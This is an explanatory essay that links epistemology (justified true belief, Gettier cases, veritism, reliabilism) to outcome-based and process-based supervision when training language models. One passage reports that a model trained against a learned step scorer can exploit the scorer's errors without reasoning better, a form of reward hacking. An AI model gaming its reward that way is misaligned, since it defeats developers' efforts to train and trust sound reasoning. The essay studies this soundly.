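# Epistemic justification versus truth as a model for endorsed AI reasoning

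## Justified belief, true belief and luck

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, distinguishes whether a belief is true from whether it is well-founded, or *epistemically justified*. The two often go together, but neither requires the other. For example, someone who believes the sky is blue because a horoscope said so has a true but unjustified belief (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Justification*).

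AI developers meet the same distinction when they train language models. They can reward a model for reaching correct answers, and can also reward it for reasoning that a reviewer has examined and approved, or *endorsed*. The practical question is what developers gain from endorsing reasoning when they could often just check the answer. Some epistemologists hold that truth is what matters and that reasoning is valuable as a means to it. Process reliabilists consider reasoning good if it is the kind that usually leads to true beliefs. Internalists tie justification to what lies within the thinker's own perspective, such as reasons open to reflection, and a reviewer who reads through an AI system's reasons is looking for something similar. Others also require that the conclusion be right because of the reasoning, and not by accident.

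### Knowledge as justified true belief

These positions grew out of a debate about what knowledge is. The usual starting point is a three-part analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out for a person S and a proposition P. S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Philosophers abbreviate the view that knowledge is justified true belief to JTB. The truth condition is there because nobody can know a falsehood. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. The belief condition requires outright belief, not just a leaning. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Suppose William tosses a coin and feels sure, with nothing to go on, that it will come up tails, and it does. His belief was true, but hardly anyone would say that he knew.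 Plato made a similar point in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates denies that jurors have knowledge when a lawyer uses sophistry to bring them to a belief that happens to be true. In the *Meno*, Socrates compares justification to a tether that holds a true belief in place with reasons.

A person can be justified in believing something without ever having defended it. Most people have never defended their belief that five plus five equals ten, and might struggle to, but they are still justified in believing it. A justified belief can also be false. A physicist of the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, and who heard every competent colleague endorse them, was justified in believing Newtonian physics, even though Einstein later showed that it was wrong. Some philosophers once resisted this idea, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely accept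 that good reasons do not guarantee true beliefs.

The analysis of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) has less historical support than textbooks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that philosophers ever widely accepted it a "convenient fiction", since it was stated mostly by its twentieth-century critics.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

Edmund Gettier (1963) raised the most famous objection to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, he argued that a person can meet all three conditions and still not know. He made the same argument against two similar accounts, Roderick Chisholm's, which requires "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer's, which requires "the right to be sure".

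Gettier began with two assumptions. First, a person can be justified in believing something false. Second, if a person is justified in believing one proposition and comes to believe another by validly deducing it from the first, they are justified in believing the second as well.

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket.
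2. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. Smith sees that this entails a further proposition: the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. He accepts the further proposition on the strength of the first. By the assumption about deduction, he is justified in doing so.
4. Unknown to Smith, the company is going to hire Smith himself. Also unknown to him, he has ten coins in his own pocket.

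Smith's conclusion about the successful applicant is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. It is true because Smith himself will get the job and has ten coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted. He believes it because he counted the coins of another man, whom he wrongly expects the company to hire.

Gettier's other case has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks Barcelona at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. In both cases, bad luck makes a well-supported premise false, and good luck makes the conclusion true anyway.

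A defender of JTB could reject one of the two assumptions. Rejecting the first would mean that justification guarantees truth. Smith would then never have been justified in thinking that Jones would get the job, so the case would not be a counterexample, but the Newtonian physicist's beliefs and most people's everyday beliefs would be unjustified too. Rejecting the second would leave unexplained how anyone learns by inference. It also would not solve the problem, because some cases involve no obvious deduction. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described one around 770 CE, in which a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, takes it for water, walks to the spot and finds real water there under a rock. Bertrand Russell described another, in which a person reads the correct time from a stopped clock because they happen to look at the right moment.

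Philosophers call a belief a *Gettier case* when it is justified but true by luck, and so seems not to be knowledge. They have proposed many repairs to the justified-true-belief (JTB) analysis, usually by adding a fourth condition, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any of them works.

### Having good reasons and believing because of them

Smith uses his evidence properly but is unlucky. People can also go wrong by having good evidence and not using it. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates this with two jurors in the trial of a Mr. Mansour, who is in fact guilty. Both have followed the trial closely and have good reason to think him guilty. Miss Knowit bases her belief in his guilt on the evidence, while Miss Not bases hers on how suspicious he looks. They have the same true belief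 and the same good reasons, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

Epistemologists have two terms for this difference. A person has *propositional justification* when they have sufficient reason to believe something, whether or not they believe it for that reason. They have *doxastic justification* (from the Greek for belief) when they hold the belief in the right way. Both jurors have propositional justification for the verdict, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified.

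The link Miss Not lacks is the *basing relation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, it holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Most analyses explain it through causation, so Miss Knowit's belief is based on the evidence because the evidence produced or sustains it. But causation alone is not enough. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and so comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers who favour causal accounts therefore add that the reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way, and they disagree about what counts as appropriate.

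Some also deny that a good argument must cause a belief for that belief to be knowledge. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client innocent of a murder because of his faith in the cards. The lawyer later finds a complicated but correct argument for his client's innocence and recognises that it is correct. But public horror at the crime and his own wish to see the killer caught are so strong that the argument alone could never have persuaded him. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman, the founder of process reliabilism, found this unconvincing, holding that the lawyer does not know if his belief depends on the cards alone. They disagree about whether it is enough for someone to have, understand and be able to recite a good argument when something else persuades them.

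Turri also argues that basing a belief on good reasons is not enough to justify it, because a person can use good reasons badly. Another of his jurors, Miss Improper, knows that Mansour had a motive, had made threats, was at the scene according to several eyewitnesses, and left fingerprints on the weapon. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but only because a tea-leaf reading indicated that such facts point to guilt. Turri's Mr. F. A. Lacy knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes that the Spurs will win, but he uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises. The rule is worthless, but his premises are true and support his conclusion, so a grader who saw only the premises and conclusion would find nothing wrong.

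The orthodox view is that a justified belief must be based on the reasons that support it, though Silva's *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* argues against this. Of the issues in the philosophical debate, this requirement bears most directly on written machine reasoning.

### Training on answers and training on steps

A large language model is a program that engineers first train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Before answering a problem, the model can write out its working, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning. They have the model produce many answers, give each a score called a reward, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce whatever scored well. The scores may come from an automatic check, from people, or from a *reward model*, a second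 model trained to predict the score.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language, using the GSM8K set of grade-school maths problems. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result. *Process supervision* gives feedback on the reasoning steps, which in their version include the last step, where the model states the answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the difference in reinforcement learning notation. At step *h* the model is in a state *s_h*, which for a maths problem is the question plus everything written so far. It takes an action *a_h*, the next step, which has a true reward *r_h = r\*(s_h, a_h)*. Process supervision reveals each *r_h* as the solution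 unfolds, while outcome supervision reveals only the total for the whole solution. If that total is just a mark for the final answer, it isn't affected by a mistake partway through that happens not to change the answer.

A computer can check a maths answer by comparing two numbers, but checking the steps usually takes people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each step of solutions that a model had written. A positive label meant that the step was correct and reasonable, a negative label that it was incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral label that it was ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that was technically still valid. The dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues used it to train a reward model that picks the best of many candidate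 solutions, but they did not go on to train the model that writes the solutions. They claim several advantages for this step-by-step feedback, which they call process supervision, including that it more directly rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". This is the clearest use of the idea of endorsement in the technical literature.

Because such labels are expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. Many use learned models that score each step, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained against such a scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to do without step labels. It trains a checking model only on whether it correctly predicts that a solution's outcome is right, on the expectation that the checker will have to examine the steps to predict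 well. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) score an entire piece of reasoning against criteria written for each problem. This is still process supervision in the broad sense, because the reward depends on the quality of the visible reasoning.

### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and an answer can be right or wrong. Reasoning is "sound" here if each step is one that a competent person with the same information could reasonably take. Logicians use the word more strictly and also require every premise to be true. The table assumes pure forms of both schemes, where outcome supervision depends only on the answer and process supervision depends only on the soundness of the steps.

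| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 16/64 = 1/4, by dividing top and bottom by 16. Both schemes reward it. | A careful forecast that a badly trailing team will lose, just before a miraculous comeback. Only process supervision rewards it. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | 16/64 = 1/4, by crossing out the two sixes. Only outcome supervision rewards it. | 12/24 = 1/4, by crossing out the two twos. Neither scheme rewards it. |

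The two schemes agree about a good solution with a right answer and a bad solution with a wrong one. They disagree about the failed forecast, where good reasoning gave a wrong answer, and the cancelled sixes, where bad reasoning gave a right one. Any difference between systems trained under the two schemes has to come from cases like these.

Mang and colleagues use the cancelled sixes as their example of a "numerical coincidence", one of several kinds of *false positive solution*, a solution with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning. There are 360 fractions smaller than one in which both numbers have two nonzero digits and the last digit on top matches the first digit below. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A pupil who used this method and met only those four would get full marks from a teacher who checked only answers,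 and would then get 12/24 wrong. This is the basic case against rewarding answers alone, but it depends on the questions, because a teacher who set a broad enough selection from the 360 would soon catch the pupil without reading any working.

The failed forecast is adapted from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Late in a match, the home team is far behind. A spectator considers the score, the time remaining and how such matches usually end, and concludes that the team will lose. In the final seconds, the team comes back to win. Her prediction was false, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Rewarding her only for the outcome would push her away from a good method because of one unlikely result, although her successes over many matches would outweigh it.

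Good reasoning rarely leads to a false answer in mathematics, where most of the experiments take place, because valid steps from true premises cannot produce one. Lightman and colleagues rely on this when they compare outcome supervision with process supervision. They reason that a wrong answer reveals at least one mistake somewhere in the solution, and that process supervision also shows where the mistake is. In school mathematics, then, the two schemes can conflict only over solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning (leaving aside errors in the answer key). In forecasting, medical diagnosis and other fields where good evidence can mislead, they can also conflict over well-reasoned answers that turn out to be false, and results from mathematics do not show how a system would fare on those.

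Process supervision in practice is also less pure than the table shows. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution along with the model's solution, and asked them to find the first "major mistake". A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The second criterion depends on where a step leads, so in forecasting it would penalise the spectator for a sensible step because of a comeback she could not have foreseen.

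Smith has strong evidence for his premise and validly deduces a true conclusion, so a Gettier case belongs in the table under sound reasoning and a right answer. Both schemes reward it, and the score does not distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. William's belief about the coin was a lucky guess, and a reviewer who asked for his reasons would reject it at once because he had none. Smith can give good reasons, so a reviewer would notice the error only by knowing, as Smith did not, that Jones was not going to get the job. The phrase "process supervision" covers both checking whether steps are true and checking whether the reasoner had good grounds for them. An annotator doing the first, with the facts to hand, would mark Smith's premise as false, while an annotator doing the second would accept it.

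The same difficulty arises if we treat a model's written reasoning as its justification. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) translates several philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. On its version of JTB, a model knows a proposition if the proposition is true, the model assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives, and the model or its inference is at least partly interpretable. The paper lists chains of thought, citations and methods that trace an output back to training data as possible sources of justification, but leaves open which of these are valid. It also includes a Gettier case in which a man sees what he takes for a sheep in a field, but the animal is a dog, and a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. A model that reported a sheep from a photograph of that field, and clearly explained what the picture showed, would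 also be right only by luck.

### Two meanings of "process"

Process reliabilism and process supervision use the word "process" differently. For a reliabilist, the process is whatever actually caused the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things from which a third follows logically. He also believes the third, but only through wishful thinking; the two premises played no part. His belief is unjustified, even though he could truthfully cite both premises if asked for an argument. For the reliabilist, justification depends on what went on in Arthur's head and how often that sort of thing leads to the truth, not on what he would write down.

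In process supervision, annotators label the sentences of a model's written reasoning, and a reward model learns to score them. If a model writes that 16/64 equals 1/4 because both numbers divide by 16, each step earns a positive label. The model may have computed the answer that way, or it may have recalled it after meeting the fraction many times in its training text. If it recalled the answer, the division played no part in producing it, like the evidence that Miss Not heard in court and did not use. The annotator would give the same labels in both cases, but a reliabilist would want to know about the recall, and might even approve of it, since memory for common fractions could be very accurate.

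## The view that accurate conclusions are what matters

A model that remembers that 16/64 equals 1/4 and a model that works it out give the same correct answer. On one view in epistemology, neither has done better on that question. Alvin Goldman defended this view in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) and called it *veritism*. According to Pritchard's *Veritism and Epistemic Value* (2016), veritists hold that true belief is the only thing good in itself from the standpoint of inquiry, and that justification, reliability and the other properties epistemologists prize are good as means to it.

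Veritists can still explain what is wrong with bad reasoning. *What is justified credence?*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes two people who are each 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that about nine in ten days following days like today have been sunny. Halim is confident because he has arranged a garden party and wants good weather. If it is sunny, both will have been equally accurate, but only Aafira's confidence is justified.

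The post derives a standard of justification from accuracy alone. Suppose a true belief has value *R*, a false belief has value −*W*, and suspending judgement has value zero. If a proposition has probability *p* given everything a person has to go on, believing it has an expected value of *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). If a false belief is three times as bad as a true belief is good, *p* must be greater than 3/4. On this account, a justified belief is the best bet for someone who wants the truth, and Halim's hopes do not make him more likely to be right. A veritist judges any disputed rule of reasoning the same way, by whether people who follow it end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones.

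### The swamping problem

If reasoning matters as a means to truth, it is unclear what it adds once we have the truth. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who has never travelled the road to Larissa, but has a correct opinion about which road it is, would guide people there as well as a man who knew the way. Socrates tries to explain why we still prize knowledge by comparing reasons to a tether that keeps true opinions from escaping.

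Linda Zagzebski illustrated the problem with espresso. Two cups are identical in taste, smell and everything else, but one came from a reliable machine and the other from an unreliable machine that happened to work this time. Pritchard asks whether anyone would pay more for the first cup. Coffee drinkers want reliable machines because they want good coffee, and once they have a good cup, its origin doesn't improve it. The value of the good coffee "swamps" the value of the reliable machine.

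Pritchard sets out the argument as follows:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, and an item already has that good, then the property adds no value to the item.
2. Justification, reliability and other epistemic properties are valuable only as means to true belief.
3. Therefore knowledge is no more valuable than merely true belief.

Philosophers usually direct this argument at reliabilists, but Pritchard points out that it applies to anyone who accepts the second premise. An internalist who values good reasons only because they lead to truth has the same problem. Adding a condition that rules out Gettier cases does not help either. If a reliable method adds no value to a belief that is already true, it is hard to see why the absence of luck would.

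### Whether a reliable route makes further truths more likely

Goldman and Erik Olsson replied in 2009 that knowledge is valuable partly for what it indicates about the future. If a good espresso came from a reliable machine, and the machine is still there, the next cup will probably be good too. Olsson's version of the claim is that

P(*F* | S knows that *p*) > P(*F* | S merely truly believes that *p*),

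where *F* stands for S acquiring more true beliefs of a similar kind.

The inequality depends on four facts about the world, which *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) illustrates with car navigation. Drivers keep facing the same kind of problem (non-uniqueness). The device they used last time is usually still available (cross-temporal access). They tend to use it again if it gave them no trouble (learning), and a device that has been reliable tends to stay reliable (generality). All four have exceptions, but Olsson claims only that they normally hold.

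He also returns to the road to Larissa. A traveller must choose correctly at three junctions, and a local man gives the right direction at the first and offers to come along. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable guide is right 90% of the time and a guesser 50%. The traveller then has an 81% chance of getting the other two junctions right with the reliable guide and a 25% chance with the guesser. If a friend warned the traveller that the first direction was a lucky guess, he would have good reason to send the guide away.

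Pritchard objects that this value belongs to the machine, not the cup. Everyone agrees that owning a reliable machine is better, but the question was whether a particular cup is better for having come from one. Olsson answers that a state can be good because it indicates something good. A reassuring medical test result is good in this way, although it doesn't make the patient healthy. This seems right, but it concedes much of Pritchard's point, because the good thing indicated is a future true belief, and the current belief is no truer for indicating it.

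Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the reply depends on regularities that could have been otherwise, when knowledge should be valuable by its nature. Someone with a few minutes to live, for example, gains nothing from the prospect of further true beliefs. This would be a serious objection if Goldman and Olsson had tried to explain why knowledge is *always* better than true belief, but they did not. Erik Carlson objects that a true belief together with the mere existence of a reliable method might predict the future just as well as knowledge does. Olsson replies that the person has to have used the method, because people go back to methods they have already used.

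Pritchard advises veritists to accept the conclusion of the swamping argument. The second premise concerns *epistemic* value, so it follows only that knowledge is no better than true belief epistemically. Knowledge might still be better in other ways, such as by being more useful.

The dispute about cups matters less to an AI developer, who is building the machine. Each reward for an answer changes the model that produces all later answers. Three of Olsson's conditions hold more or less by design: users keep asking similar questions, the model stays available, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The remaining condition, generality, can fail because a method that worked on the training problems may not work on others.

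### Two routes to the same answer

A hypothetical model can answer maths problems either by deriving the answer or by recalling the answer to a similar-looking problem from training.

| | Right on training problems | Right on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Derivation** | 80% | 80% |
| **Recall** | 95% | 10% |

Suppose the developers give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model starts by using each route half the time. Its average reward is 0.875, with recall averaging 0.95 and derivation 0.80. Training therefore makes recall more common, and if nothing else intervenes, the model ends up using it every time. It then scores 95% on the training problems but 10% on new ones, so rewarding outcomes has selected the route that does worse on new problems.

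The example also shows the limits of Goldman and Olsson's reply. Before training, the model's expected accuracy on new problems is 45%, the average of 80% for derivation and 10% for recall. Suppose we see it get one training problem right but don't know which route it used. The right answer is slightly more likely to have come from recall (54%) than from derivation (46%). If the model keeps using the same route, the right answer therefore lowers its expected accuracy on new problems to 42%. If we learned that the model had derived the answer, our estimate would rise to 80%. So a veritist has a reason to care how the model reached its answer, because that information helps predict whether its later answers will be right.

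The developers' mistake was rewarding truth on too narrow a set of problems, not rewarding truth itself. If a fraction *q* of the problems are new to the model, recall is right on 0.95 − 0.85*q* of all the problems, and derivation is right more often once *q* exceeds about 18%. If at least a fifth of the training problems were new, rewarding correct answers would favour derivation, without anyone reading the working. The developers would need a continuing supply of new problems, because a problem stops being new once the model has trained on it.

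A veritist also has no objection to recall itself. If a model will only be used on its training problems, recall is the better method. The best model would recall answers to familiar problems and derive the rest, scoring 95% on familiar problems and 80% on new ones. On the training problems alone, this model receives the same reward as one that always recalls, so outcome reward would give the developers no reason to prefer it.

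This view is weakest when developers can't test a model's accuracy on the problems that matter. They may not know what users will ask, or the right answers may not be available for years. Inspecting the model's method could then give them the best evidence of its future accuracy, provided the inspection shows how the model actually reached its conclusions.

### Relying on results without reading reasons

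The truth-first position is strongest where developers have a trustworthy way of checking answers. Such a checker accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, is hard to satisfy by any other means, and is cheap enough to run on large numbers of fresh problems. Comparing a number with an answer key comes much closer to this than scoring the steps does. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, cites clear-cut checks to help explain why reasoning models have improved so steadily in coding and maths: code runs or it doesn't, and a proof is correct or it isn't. He made the point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026. (Code that runs can still do the wrong thing, so the quality of the tests matters too.)

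AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, shows that people will rely on a system because of its results alone. It writes out no reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that it relies on extremely complex statistical associations that nobody has identified but that seem to work. Biologists can compare its predictions with structures determined by experiment, and a good record gives them a reason to trust it on similar proteins. That record is weaker evidence about proteins unlike those already compared, which is the same problem that new questions raise.

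Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, took a similar attitude to reasoning models in the same article. "We're trying to be useful," he said, and he thought discussing what the models can do was more productive than arguing over how they do it. Mitchell disagreed and wanted "the right answer for the right reason", so that people could trust the systems even in fields where they can't verify the results.

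Part of this disagreement is about evidence. If Mitchell values right reasons because they make the next answer more trustworthy, a veritist can agree with her. The remaining question is how well those reasons predict accuracy compared with a long record of checked answers. In fields where many answers can be checked, Bubeck's position is hard to fault. In a field where nobody can check the answers, no such record exists, and the reasons Mitchell asks for are the only evidence available.

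### Proofs that a computer can check

Research mathematics complicates the contrast between answers and reasons. A school problem often has a number for an answer, but a research problem usually asks for a proof, which is itself an argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) noted that, unlike short-answer maths, such work is hard to verify without expert review.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes much of that difficulty. Once someone has translated a proof into Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from what came before, so the check covers both the result and its justification. A model rewarded for a proof that Lean accepts can't earn the reward with an unsound step, which rules out the false positive solutions that occur with answer-checking. The model may still have found the proof by recall, guesswork or trial and error, but a veritist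 would not mind, because the justification is in the proof and doesn't depend on how the model found it.

OpenAI has published results with and without this kind of check. When it announced ten results in August 2026, the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a step that hasn't been proved (Quartz, 2026). On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*).

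The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the half or more that Lean had not verified (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

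A truth-first reader should treat formally verified and unformalized manuscripts differently. Such a reader can accept a Lean proof whatever the model's record, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important. An unformalized manuscript comes from a system whose reliability outsiders can't easily estimate, so even a reader who cares only about truth has to inspect the reasoning. That takes experts a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

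Sutherland also argued that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. A veritist should agree, because OpenAI chose which proofs to publish, and seeing the failures would help us judge how reliable the model is. In the espresso argument, we would likewise need to know about the bad cups to judge the machine.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A formal check in Lean could show that such a result was true without making the paper any easier to follow. A veritist can say that clear proofs are useful because they help mathematicians find further truths. Pritchard suggests, more strongly, that understanding may be valuable in itself, as part of a good life,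 in a way that a bare true belief is not. If he is right, a record of correct answers could not give mathematicians all they want when they try to understand why a theorem holds.

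## The view that good reasoning is reliable reasoning

Veritists value a method's past results because those results help predict later ones. Process reliabilists go further and hold that a belief is justified *because* it came from a method that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the reasoner can explain why the method works.

### Goldman's two clauses

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain justification without using terms that already presuppose it, such as "good grounds" or "has reason to believe". He allowed himself only terms like "believes", "true", "causes" and "probable" (meaning how often something happens). He compared this to act-utilitarianism, which explains right action in terms of happiness without using moral terms.

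Goldman first looked at theories that ignore how a person came to hold a belief, and found counterexamples to each. In one, a man called Humperdink studies logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "either/or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across a forty-part statement, one part of which is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule. He can't be wrong, since he has to exist to believe anything. But his belief is not justified, because it comes from a rule he had no reason to trust.

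Goldman then compared causes of belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation give unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning give justified ones. The good processes are reliable, meaning that the beliefs they produce are generally true, and the bad ones often produce errors. He turned this observation into two clauses:

1. **Base clause.** If a belief results immediately from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs, it is justified.
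2. **Recursive clause.** If a belief results immediately from a process that does take other beliefs as inputs, it is justified provided that the process is at least *conditionally reliable* and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Goldman needed this weaker standard because even perfect deduction can produce falsehoods from false premises. The base clause covers processes such as perception, and the recursive clause covers inference and memory. A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified.

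Neither clause requires certainty, and Goldman left it vague how reliable a process has to be. He thought justification comes in degrees, so someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified than someone who glimpsed it from far away. A person also doesn't need to know that their belief is justified. Someone who once had compelling evidence and has forgotten it can still be justified, because justification depends on the belief's history.

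On this theory, Smith, the job applicant in Gettier's example, is justified if believing what the company president says is a reliable way to form beliefs. Goldman left the question of what else knowledge requires to the literature on Gettier cases.

The recursive clause has an awkward consequence for long arguments, which Goldman acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time when the previous step was right, and any error makes the conclusion false. After twenty steps, the conclusion has only a 36% chance of being true (0.95²⁰). If 95% is reliable enough for each step, the clause makes the conclusion justified even though it is probably false. Goldman replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a theory with other aims might need stricter principles. A reviewer who approves reasoning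 one step at a time needs those stricter principles. For a 90% chance of a true conclusion after twenty steps, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

### Calculating a method's reliability

Reliability is a proportion, so we can sometimes calculate it. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. The trick applies to any fraction of the form (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are digits from 1 to 9, and it always gives *a*/*c*. Of the 360 such fractions smaller than one, 324 have *a* less than *b*, and the other 36 have *a* equal to *b* and *c* larger than both.

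The trick gives the right answer when *c*(10*a* + *b*) = *a*(10*b* + *c*), which simplifies to

*c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab*.

The right-hand side is a multiple of 5, so either *c* is 5 or 9*a* + *b* is a multiple of 5.

- If *c* is 5, then *b* = 9*a*/(2*a* − 1). For fractions smaller than one, this gives a whole number only when *a* is 1 or 2, which yields 19/95 and 26/65.
- If 9*a* + *b* is a multiple of 5, then *b* is either equal to *a* or 5 more than *a*. If they are equal, *c* has to equal them as well, and the fraction is not smaller than one. If *b* is 5 more, then *c* = 2*a*(*a* + 5)/(2*a* + 1), which is a whole number only when *a* is 1 or 4. This yields 16/64 and 49/98.

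The trick of cancelling the shared digit works in only 4 of the 360 cases, or about 1.1%. The pupil's belief that 16/64 equals 1/4 is true, but a reliabilist would call it unjustified because the trick nearly always gives the wrong answer.

A teacher who reads the working would also reject it, but for a different reason: the pupil has treated the digits as if they were factors. The two judgments differ when a pupil simplifies 10/20 by crossing out the zeros without knowing why this works. Crossing out a final zero from both numbers divides each by ten, so the method never fails. The pupil's answer is justified under Goldman's two clauses, but it would not satisfy a teacher who wants the pupil to give a reason.

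If reliability is what makes a belief justified, outcomes are evidence of justification, and one way to check reasoning is to check many of its answers. This differs from rewarding each answer for being right. The football spectator who wrongly predicted a defeat used a method that is right about most matches, so a reliabilist counts her false prediction as justified. A single result is weak evidence of a method's reliability, but a long record can be strong evidence. A method that fails on one problem in a hundred has only about a 5% chance of solving 300 randomly chosen problems without a mistake.

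The check also has to be independent of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, but her investigation could never have shown that the gauge was wrong. Developers would make the same mistake if they graded a model against answers that the same model had supplied.

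Even with independent results, developers have to work out which method to attribute them to and whether that method will do as well on new cases.

### The generality problem

A single piece of reasoning happens only once, so it has no success rate of its own. To give it one, we have to treat it as an instance of a general type of process, and it always belongs to many types. Goldman raised this *generality problem* in his original paper, and Conee and Feldman pressed it in 1998. The pupil's answer to 16/64 illustrates the problem. The model's figure in the table is invented.

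| Description of the method | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Cancelling a shared six | 2 of 48 | 4.2% |
| Cancelling a shared digit | 4 of 360 | 1.1% |
| This model answering fraction questions | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |

All four descriptions could be true of a model that usually divides properly but cancelled the sixes this time. The answer is justified under the first or last description and unjustified under the other two. Unless reliabilists can say which description counts, their theory doesn't determine whether the answer is justified.

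Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs about any subject. This rules out "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. It also rules out "cancelling the sixes in 16/64". But taken strictly, the requirement also seems to rule out long division, which works only on numbers.

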